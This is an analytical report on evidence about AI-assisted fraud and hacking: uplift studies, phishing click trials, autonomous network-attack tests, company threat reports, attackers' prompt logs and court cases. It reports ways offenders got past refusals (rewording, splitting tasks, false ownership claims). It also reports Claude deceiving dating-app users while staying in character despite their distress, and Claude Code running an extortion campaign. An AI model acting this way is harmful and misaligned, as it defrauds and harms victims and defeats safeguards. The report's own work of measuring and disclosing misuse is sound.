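The study's design probably makes the models look less helpful than they could be to a determined criminal. The researchers fixed the messages in advance to compare wordings fairly, but a real offender would rephrase after a refusal or ask for whatever an answer left out. They also used only low-effort jailbreaks. The study covered only text, while much of the reported AI-related fraud involves fake images and video.

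The study also tested models that are now several generations old. Almost nothing scored in the top two levels of each scale, partly because a five or six on actionability required software that could carry out tasks by itself. The institute's later tests of network attacks show that leading models can now do this, at least in hacking.

Another weakness is that Mai and colleagues had experts estimate from experience what a search engine would turn up, rather than having anyone attempt the tasks with one. If the experts overestimated how easily a beginner finds such material, the study understates how much the models help, and it overstates their help if the experts erred the other way.

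The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed reasonably well with the human experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.72 against them on actionability, compared with 0.85 between the experts themselves. On information access, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. But high actionability scores were rare, so if GPT-4.1 wrongly gave a four to just 2 percent of the answers that deserved less, about a third of the high scores would be mistakes.

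Nobody used the answers to deceive anyone, either. A romance scammer may get a usable script from a chatbot but lack the patience to keep up a relationship for months.

### Why Reuters and the institute reached different headlines

Reuters showed that leading chatbots would write phishing emails when given a simple excuse. Mai and colleagues found "relatively minimal uplift". Both findings can be right because Reuters tested whether chatbots would comply, while Mai and colleagues measured how much the chatbots helped.

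The reporters took one scam email as enough to show that the guardrails had failed. The institute's scales would give a ready-to-send email a four for actionability but perhaps only a two for information access, since anyone can find similar emails online. The institute averaged scores like these with those for answers about every other stage of the crime, including many refusals.

The reporters also kept trying with new excuses and new sessions, and published the most telling exchanges, whereas the institute reported all its results. Still, 5.6 percent of about 100,000 answers is roughly 5,600 pieces of ready-to-use criminal material, which could supply examples for many news stories about failing guardrails.

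The institute's study and the 240-request count that Heiding and Lermen made for the Reuters project have only two models in common, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The institute did not test Gemini, DeepSeek or GPT-5, so its low average does not apply to them.

Neither project measured uplift directly. The institute only estimated its web-search baseline, and the Reuters trial with 108 older volunteers included no human-written emails for comparison. Other researchers have compared AI-written phishing emails with human-written ones.

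### AI-written and human-written phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of email. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or group. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, for a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, and explained only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that they had tracked the clicks.

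| Email | How the researchers tailored it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past email filters | Slightly, with a mention of a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | To the group, with one offer of a research project for everyone | 54% |
| Written by AI | To each person, using a profile that software compiled from the web | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | To each person, using the same kind of profile | 56% |

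The measured benefit of AI depends on the baseline, since the AI emails scored 42 percentage points higher than the spam but no higher than the experts' email.

With groups this small, only the comparison with spam is reliable. The 95 percent interval for the gain over spam runs from about 19 to 65 points, so the AI emails almost certainly did better. The interval for the comparison with experts runs from about 27 points worse to 27 points better. Heiding and colleagues describe the AI as performing on par with human experts, but the trial could easily have missed a large difference. They would have needed about 390 people in each group to detect a 10-point gap reliably. They chose a sample size that could detect a large effect, which suits the comparison with spam but not the one with experts.

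The AI tailored each email to one person's projects, interests and colleagues, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. The experts' 54 percent therefore reflects how well one idea worked, and another expert's idea might have done much better or worse. The spam email was also a single text. Since the experts did as well as the AI, the large gain over spam probably came from relevance and careful writing, which a skilled person can also provide.

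The automation is a stronger reason for concern. The software searched the web for each volunteer, wrote a profile and produced the email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of the volunteers, although the volunteers had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to identify. The models never refused to gather this information. They sometimes refused to write the emails, but the researchers got round this with little difficulty.

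One email by a human expert works for 25 people at universities, but a fraudster who wants to reach 10,000 people in different jobs would need many different emails. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences, provided that attackers recover the cost of building the software. This figure comes from an economic model, not from criminals' accounts. By this estimate, AI could benefit fraudsters greatly even if its emails never outperform an expert's.

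The models in that trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers presented the result as progress, because several studies from the previous year had found that AI needed human help to match experts. Heiding had also worked on one of the earlier human trials.

### Trials at work and newer studies

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written phishing emails with ones by communications professionals in a large organisation. Lateral phishing comes from inside the victim's organisation, usually from an account that a criminal has taken over. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of research on AI and network security, the AI-written emails worked as well as the professionals' emails. Emails that drew on internal information were especially good at getting employees to respond. Professional writers are a demanding baseline,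 but a criminal would first need access to the account and the internal information, which a chatbot's writing ability does not provide.

Heiding and Lermen describe large phishing simulations that Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran on employees of three organisations. The simulations included traditional phishing emails, emails with QR codes and emails written by AI. A workplace simulation can reach people during their normal work, which is more realistic than emailing volunteers who signed up for a study. It also makes larger groups practical, and these are badly needed to compare AI with human writers.

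Studies disagree on whether AI-written phishing emails are as effective as human-written ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, lists one study in which the human-written emails were more effective. Differences in models, human writers and personalisation could all produce such disagreements, so whether AI or humans write more effective phishing emails is too broad a question to have one answer.

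*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined what makes AI-written emails convincing, using participants' ratings instead of clicks. The researchers used AI to write emails based on people's public social media posts. Participants rated these as less suspicious and more realistic than real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, with average realism ratings of 4.17 for the AI emails and 3.77 for the real ones. Among 35 AI emails, the better personalised ones generally aroused less suspicion. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

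The baseline in that study may favour the AI. A collection of known phishing emails includes only those that somebody recognised, so it may lack the most convincing human-written ones. As with the spam in the 2024 trial, a weak human email makes the AI look better than a good one would.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested AI-written emails with four levels of workplace detail, each adding to the one before. Participants said how convincing they found the emails and what they would do with them. The paper describes earlier findings on AI's persuasiveness as mixed, and warns that choosing "open the link" in a survey is not the same as clicking it.

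The click trials are good evidence that AI can write phishing messages that are far better than generic spam, but much weaker evidence about how AI compares with a skilled person. A fraudster who already writes well probably benefits mostly from the time AI saves on research, writing and translation.

### What stronger models change

An offender who gets a phishing email or advice from a chatbot still has to carry out the crime. The latest models can do much of the work of breaking into a computer network themselves, so rating their written answers is no longer enough to measure how much they help offenders.

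In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a UK AI Security Institute simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in which the designers had deliberately left a way in. It failed to complete another simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The institute noted that the model's performance was still improving at the limit of the computing budget, so a failure on a fixed budget did not prove that the model lacked the ability.

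The institute then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the abstract of the institute's technical report, says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves when nobody has planted one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

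The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two of the three OpenAI models it tested broke in every time they completed a run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

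The "five hours" in the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

Twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent on this network. How well the result carries over to other networks is much less certain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions, and several of them made the attack easier:

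- **Safeguards.** The institute switched off the protections against hacking that OpenAI applies to the public product.
- **Defenders.** The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
- **Starting point.** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no passwords or other login details.
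- **Size.** The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This left less to explore but also fewer ways in.

The models also had no internet access, which could have made their task harder. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The simulation had no defenders, which may matter most for judging the danger to a real company. The median attack took more than 15 hours, which would give a security team time to notice it, and the model's experiments may set off alarms. But many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night. The next version of the simulation will test attackers outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold, which will show how much the setup error helped.

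The test measured the model's capability but not its uplift, which is how much it would add to what an attacker could do alone. The institute gave no success rate for human attackers on the same network. Some news coverage compared the five months it took to build the network with the five-hour attack, but building a network and breaking into it are different tasks. A skilled hacker might also succeed, in which case the model would mainly save time and wages. A person with no hacking skills would presumably have almost no chance of breaking into a network like this alone, so nearly all of the model's success would be uplift for him, if he could get the model to do the work.

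How much a chatbot helps an offender depends on the safeguards the institute switched off. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help, according to Thesis9. A more permissive version is available only to approved security professionals. OpenAI had already made GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. An offender therefore has to get past the refusals, avoid monitoring and keep the account open for as long as the attack takes.

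Attackers mostly seem to use weaker tools than those tested in the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of such attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them "no new capability", although the attackers worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its first assessment concerns tools already in criminal use, while the Zero Energy test shows what criminals could gain if models as capable as Astra became available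 without safeguards.

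## What AI and security companies report catching

In a threat report, an AI or security company describes misuse it has detected. These reports show what real offenders asked chatbots for, often over weeks of conversation, whereas tests and trials measure what an offender could get from a chatbot. But the company chooses whom to investigate and which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the conversations behind the report.

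### From a flag to a published case

Some investigations begin with an automated alert. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), staff looked further, partly because the research was meant for a military institute, and found a reseller platform that gave dozens of scientists covert access to Claude. Other investigations begin with a tip, as when the research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a network producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

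Investigators then examine the conversations, which may be in languages they don't speak. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a network that wrote fake job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. OpenAI's staff used AI translation to follow it.

One account may show only a small part of an operation, so investigators look for other accounts in the same operation. These accounts may share an internet connection, or their users may paste in the same long instructions. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account because they shared a hosting setup.

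The company then bans the accounts, passes details to other companies or the authorities, and may build a new classifier from what it learned. Banned users may return, as the operator of the reseller platform did within days.

Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so readers can't judge ordinary misuse from them.

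### What each company can see

Since February 2025, OpenAI has reported at least five times on scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) covers accounts that wrote and translated chats for romance and investment fraud. In June, the company described fake job offers. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), from October, adds networks in Myanmar and Nigeria. In February 2026, the company described a group that posed as law firms and US authorities to defraud people who had already lost money to scammers, as Robbie (2026) reported in *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI*. The fifth report, on the Cambodian city of Poipet, came out on 31 July 2026. Each ban removed a network, but the series suggests that bans did not keep such gangs off ChatGPT for long.

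Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and follows three reports from 2025. Besides fraud and hacking, it deals with propaganda, surveillance, weapons and the copying of AI models. Many of the users it describes worked for governments, so the report's length doesn't indicate how much ordinary crime there was.

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Gemini accounts, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. The series has used increasingly dramatic language. In January 2025 Google found that offenders used Gemini mostly to work more productively. That November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". The February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity gains, but the May edition described use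 on an "industrial scale", and in the title of the November 2026 edition Google declared that such activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold".

Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that her group had so far seen only one confirmed case of a criminal using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw that its maker has not yet fixed (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). She expected that other such exploits were already in use, which is a reasonable inference, but her group had not confirmed any. Offenders can also do plenty of damage with known flaws, so having only one confirmed case does not refute Google's wider warning.

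Microsoft often sees attacks from the victim's side because so many organisations use its software. In July 2026 its researchers described a method of stealing data and delivering malicious software that they called CaptiveCrunch. Two months later Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking spy who used this method against hotel guests had also used Claude to automate much of his work. Anthropic's evidence showed how AI had contributed to the attack Microsoft described.

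Companies can also pool such evidence privately. At the hearing where Joyce testified, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a channel for its members to share information about threats. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers of Grok and DeepSeek, two of the chatbots that readily helped Reuters with phishing, do not belong to the forum.

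### The Poipet scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The gang ran several frauds at once. Some members posed as romantic partners and then recommended investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling winnings or pretended to be police officers collecting fines.

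OpenAI divides the scams into three steps, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting:

1. **First contact (the ping).** ChatGPT wrote and translated messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and helped create social media posts for invented people. The scammers chose the false identities and the kind of fraud.
2. **Emotional pressure (the zing).** Messages used romantic language, promised guaranteed returns, asked for secrecy or warned that a bonus was about to expire. The scammers kept these conversations going and often combined one type of scam with another.
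3. **Payment (the sting).** The scammers told victims to pay a deposit, a fee or a fictitious fine, and to send a screenshot as proof. They used AI-generated pictures of passports, legal notices, share purchases and a cryptocurrency trading screen to support the story.

Gang members also used ChatGPT for office work, including writing announcements, translating for colleagues and recording workers' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines. They used it to create advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas to people who took "chatter" jobs. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which fits other accounts of trafficked workers in such compounds, but OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

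None of these tasks was new to scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already found that offenders were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones. Good translation may still help a great deal when a gang's workers and victims speak different languages. It lets a compound target more people and use workers who could not have written the messages themselves.

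There is much less evidence of how much harm the gang did. Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI wrote that they "may have interacted with hundreds of targets". The messages also mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, which the company could not verify. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported this as evidence that hundreds of victims had lost thousands of dollars. But a target who ignored the first message is not a victim, and scammers may exaggerate their earnings to impress a boss.

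A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the gang had used ChatGPT, how much it had paid OpenAI in subscriptions, and why the company had needed WhatsApp to alert it. In its account, OpenAI does not answer the first two questions, and on the third it says only that its investigation followed a lead from WhatsApp. One likely reason is that WhatsApp can receive complaints from the people being cheated, while a request to translate an affectionate message looks harmless inside ChatGPT. That would explain the delay, but it would still be a gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

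### Dating apps with mostly artificial members

AI played a much larger part in another fraud. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had built more than 20 dating apps whose supposedly human members were mostly Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fake members exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

Claude held the conversations without supervision. The studio told it never to admit to being automated, to avoid video calls, and to move each user through a fixed series of stages. Human workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video or following a user on social media. The apps showed about one real person for every three artificial ones, which made the service look genuine. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time to the human workers, who tapped one. A third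 model made profile pictures.

Claude generated about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. If a paid worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people to match it. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud study measured the quality of single answers to a romance scammer, so it could not measure the benefit of carrying on thousands of conversations at once.

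No single conversation revealed the deception, because each looked like the role-play that many legitimate companion apps offer. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. This was a clear guardrail failure, which Anthropic reported against its own interest. The report gives no figure for how much money the users lost.

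One reader of Schneier's blog hoped that crime syndicates would replace kidnapped workers with AI. The dating apps show that this is partly possible, but also why a gang might keep some people to convince suspicious victims.

### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August 2025, describes an offender who used Claude Code to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. Claude Code is a version of the model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude took part in every phase:

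1. **Finding targets.** It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country.
2. **Breaking in.** It gave live help during the intrusions, identifying important systems and collecting login details.
3. **Avoiding detection.** It wrote malicious software and changed it when security products blocked the first attempts.
4. **Sorting the loot.** It picked out medical, financial and personal records from the stolen files.
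5. **Demanding money.** It used the victims' financial records to suggest a price and wrote a separate ransom note for each.

The offender set the goal and wrote standing instructions that listed preferred methods and gave a cover story. Within those limits, Claude chose how to enter a network and which data to take. The model carried out much of the crime itself, whereas typical press tests check whether a chatbot will write a scam email.

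The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though the report's summary says some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. The ransom note and plans in its report are simulations based on the case. The company banned the accounts and began work on a classifier for this type of activity.

A year later Anthropic described similar crimes on a larger scale. It attributed them to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate used software to search 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in them by mistake. Another broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In one attack, the offenders used a single stolen key to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

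AI agents did nearly all the work in parts of this campaign, but people generally still decided whom to attack, how to make money and whether the results were any good. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. More automation therefore did not always mean more harm. The attacks relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing rather than new techniques, which fits the view of Britain's cyber agency that AI tools mostly make familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

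### Logs from the attackers' own computers

All these accounts come from the company that supplied the AI or from its partners. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research arm Talos, drew instead on prompt logs that Talos researchers had collected. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record users' requests in these files, and some offenders had left them on their machines, together with stolen data and unfinished software.

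Such evidence is rare because it depends on an offender's mistake. Security researchers more often have only the finished malicious program, and Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* explains that most of AI's contribution isn't visible there. A program that took a beginner two hours with a chatbot may look the same as one that took an expert a week without it. An AI company has only the conversations with its own model and may not know what happened next. Logs from the attacker's computer can cover several companies' models and be found alongside the results.

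Talos found that guardrails gave little protection. Offenders needed no sophisticated technique to get past them. They split a task into harmless-looking parts or falsely claimed to own the systems involved. One model flagged a plan for a mass mailing as close to phishing, but dropped the warning when the sender claimed that the addresses belonged to his own former users. His website's history contradicts that claim.

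Some users failed to get past a model's refusal. One model refused to attack a working website without written permission, and another refused to make a page for stealing passwords. A third responded with suspicion to a man who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after giving him a basic version. One offender gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one.

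The logs also record failures that a company's report would probably miss. The mass mailer's messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the period covered, and much of the AI's work went into repairing faults it had caused. Another user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in. A third offender, who stole login details, had a list of 9,180 target systems and files containing data from 54 of them. If he tried them all, his success rate was about 0.6 percent, though even 54 break-ins can do serious damage.

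In one case, Talos had proof that an offender made money but not that AI helped him do it. He had taken over hundreds of other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, and records confirmed payments to his account. He also used AI constantly to manage his servers, but none of the recovered conversations showed him using it to build or run the cryptocurrency scheme.

The logs are a biased sample, because offenders who leave them where others can find them are probably less careful than average. Talos does not say how many logs it collected or what share of requests the models refused, so the claim that guardrails failed "across the board" is an expert's summary of cases rather than a measured rate. Talos acknowledges that some of the users may have been legitimate security testers.

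Press coverage again removed some of the uncertainty. Talos wrote that the man with the website-flooding tool "seemed to already control" nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that the man had used a model to build the tool, "eventually controlling" the televisions. This wording suggests that AI gave him control of the televisions, though Talos left open how he got it.

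### How much skill an offender still needs

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Talos found that what offenders could achieve depended largely on the skill they already had. Beginners produced tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers.

The companies disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for roughly 8 percent of the variation (0.28 squared).

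But the score measures how worrying a user's activity was, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. A beginner can ask for dangerous things and score highly even if his software never works. Talos could sometimes see that such software did not work. The findings are compatible if AI lets many more people attempt an advanced attack but still gives experts a better chance of completing one.

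Guru and colleagues also found that most users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mainly malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Anthropic selected only accounts it knew enough about to classify, so these proportions would leave out an offender who asked two vague questions and left.

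### Bans without a denominator

In the same study, the share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two periods, the margin of error on that increase would be about 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Better detection is a more plausible one. The number of offenders a company catches is the product of two unknowns:

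*bans* = *offenders* × *share caught*

The number of accounts a company bans doesn't by itself show whether crime grew or the company caught a larger share of it. Suppose a company bans 100 fraudsters one year and 200 the next. The number of fraudsters may have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while the company caught 10 percent each year, or it may have stayed at 1,000 while the share caught rose from 10 to 20 percent.

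The same reasoning applies to the mix of offenders. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at finding high-risk users relative to low-risk ones, the high-risk share would rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent without any change in what offenders did. Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed, but point out that users also asked for more help inside networks they had already entered. That supports their view, though better detection of such requests would produce the same pattern. They also state that the number of offenders using AI is growing, but a rising share of selected accounts does not show this.

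Even a complete count of banned accounts would not show how many criminals were using a service. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. Counting those accounts as scammers or hackers would greatly overstate crime, because the case is a dispute over intellectual property. Counting accounts can also understate the number of people involved. Anthropic found that a reseller was sharing a single account among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

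A company could have the same reviewers check, say, 100,000 randomly chosen conversations every six months, using the same rules. If they found 20 cases of attempted fraud in the first sample and 40 in the second, readers would have a rate and could see whether it had changed. The reviewers would still miss fraud that looked innocent, but in roughly the same way each time. OpenAI already samples past conversations to forecast how often a new model will break its rules, so the idea is practical.

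### What the companies cannot see

Each AI company sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI acknowledged in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it is "only one part of the world of AI". By October, it was finding more offenders who used several models, as the dating-app studio later did. Banning such a user may stop the crime or only remove one of several tools.

Even the company that provides a model cannot see some of its use. Some business services keep no record of conversations, and the reseller that served the virus researchers used one. Offenders also steal access keys from legitimate customers. For about three weeks, a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key, which made his requests appear to come from an honest business.

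Developers cannot monitor how people use models that they run privately. In one of the surveillance cases, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. A ban would also not affect software that a gang built with a hosted chatbot but ran on an open-weight model.

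This makes reassuring findings as uncertain as alarming ones. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt at copying. Stronger safeguards may have kept offenders away, and the company describes one researcher whom its classifiers restricted to weaker models. But the report would also leave out any offenders who hid their purpose well.

The companies know even less about outcomes, because they usually can't see what a user does with a message or program after copying it out of the chat. Anthropic says it tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It has no comparison group of offenders who didn't use AI, so its judgments are informed opinions about what would otherwise have happened, not measurements like those in the phishing trials.

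### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

A company that sells security has a reason to make attackers sound formidable. On 16 November 2026, the day Google released its latest tracker, its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) paired the warning about autonomous attacks with a Google product that uses Gemini to stop them. Joyce also spent part of her testimony on the company's defensive products. Talos, whose parent company sells protection for AI systems, urged organisations to start using AI agents in their security teams.

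In *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Google's threat researchers acknowledge that it can be hard to separate hype from reality, but the title is itself a sales argument for AI defences. Matt Johnston, who writes about security practice, disputes the claim that attackers will always win unless defenders also use AI, saying that defence "doesn't actually work that way". His point has some force, since replacing a stolen password or fixing an old flaw stops an AI agent as well as a person.

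Google's Joyce argued that current defences assume human response times, and that attackers with AI can exploit a newly announced flaw before anyone has repaired it. The three-hour takeover in Anthropic's report supports her point about speed, whatever the merits of the products on offer. A company that reviews its alerts each morning would have discovered that attack too late.

AI developers have an additional motive, because a report that criminals find a model useful also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude in its report, an accusation that also serves its commercial interests. But developers also have strong reasons to say little, because publishing a case reveals that their product helped an offender, may expose them to lawsuits, and reminds customers that staff can read some conversations.

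These motives make some statements more believable than others. Anthropic's claim that it disrupted every operation it describes reflects well on the company, and outsiders cannot confirm that the offenders didn't open new accounts. Its admission that Claude first refused to help Chinese police identify people for "control" but gave way after further prompting is easier to believe, because the company gains little from it. Details also deserve more trust when a second party can check them, as with Microsoft's separate account of the hotel attacks or WhatsApp's tip about Poipet.

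## Individual crimes in which AI was used

AI companies find misuse by searching accounts on their own services. Courts, police and reporters usually start with a victim, an arrest or a worker who has escaped, and learn only later that AI was involved. Unlike threat reports, their cases often include a known offender and outcome, and sometimes the offender's own explanation of why he used AI.

A well-documented case proves that something happened once, but not how often it happens, because reporters choose cases that involve chatbots and police rarely announce that an offender didn't use AI. It also doesn't show that AI made a difference. If a tenth of the adults in a town use chatbots, roughly a tenth of its burglars probably do too, even if chatbots are useless for burglary. Judging AI's effect requires knowing what the offender could have done without it. Some cases contain good evidence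 of this, and others almost none.

### Forced workers in the scam compounds

Three former forced workers told Reuters how scam compounds used ChatGPT. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) gives the most detail about one of them, Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan. A recruitment agency had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. He says he was instead abducted at the airport and taken to KK Park, a heavily guarded compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months among hundreds of other captives.

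Okindo's job was to contact American estate agents who advertised on property websites, pose as a wealthy investor and talk them into putting money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. He used ChatGPT to sound like a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer, including local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a town's housing market, he pasted the question into the chatbot and sent back a version of the answer.

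Guardrails would probably not have caught such requests, because only the asker's identity makes a question about house prices in Alabama suspicious. OpenAI pointed to its refusals and account bans but declined to comment further on Okindo's account.

Without ChatGPT, Okindo would still have had the bosses' scripts, which set out day by day when to discuss property and when to bring up cryptocurrency. He could have looked up house prices with a search engine, but that would have been slower, and he had to keep at least ten conversations going at once. The bosses demanded at least two deposits a day. If he approached 60 agents in a six-day week, one in five would have had to pay to meet that demand, so the target is not evidence of how well the chatbot worked.

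One of the other two men, who is Burmese, came closer to comparing his work before and after ChatGPT. He was already being forced to run romance scams in 2022, and said ChatGPT's release transformed his job. It let him court dozens of people at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and he thought the better writing made victims trust him more. This is one man's memory of his own work, and he could have used ChatGPT for only a few weeks of 2022, because it came out at the end of November.

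Reuters could not verify all of Okindo's story. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his story broadly matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. Okindo says AI made captive workers more productive, but the bosses still needed them, and beat those who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. He got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity to KK Park and other compounds.

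### Hacking cases in Japan

Several of the clearest hacking cases come from Japan, perhaps only because Japanese police and newspapers readily mention a suspect's use of a chatbot. These cases are therefore not evidence that such crimes are more common there.

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, 25, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. He was reportedly the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving the technology (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*). The virus was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hayashi made it at home in March 2023 by combining answers from several AI systems. According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, he got past their refusals by rewording his requests and finished the code in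 under six hours.

The court sentenced him to three years in prison but suspended it for four years. Protos left out the suspension, so its readers would assume he went to prison.

Hayashi told police that he wanted to make money and "thought I could do anything if I asked AI", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems*. Police knew of no damage, and he is not known to have earned anything from the virus. His offence was making it, so the case did not depend on whether it would have worked against a real company or whether he could have written it alone. His statement suggests that his confidence in AI led him to try. If so, he might not have committed the offence without chatbots.

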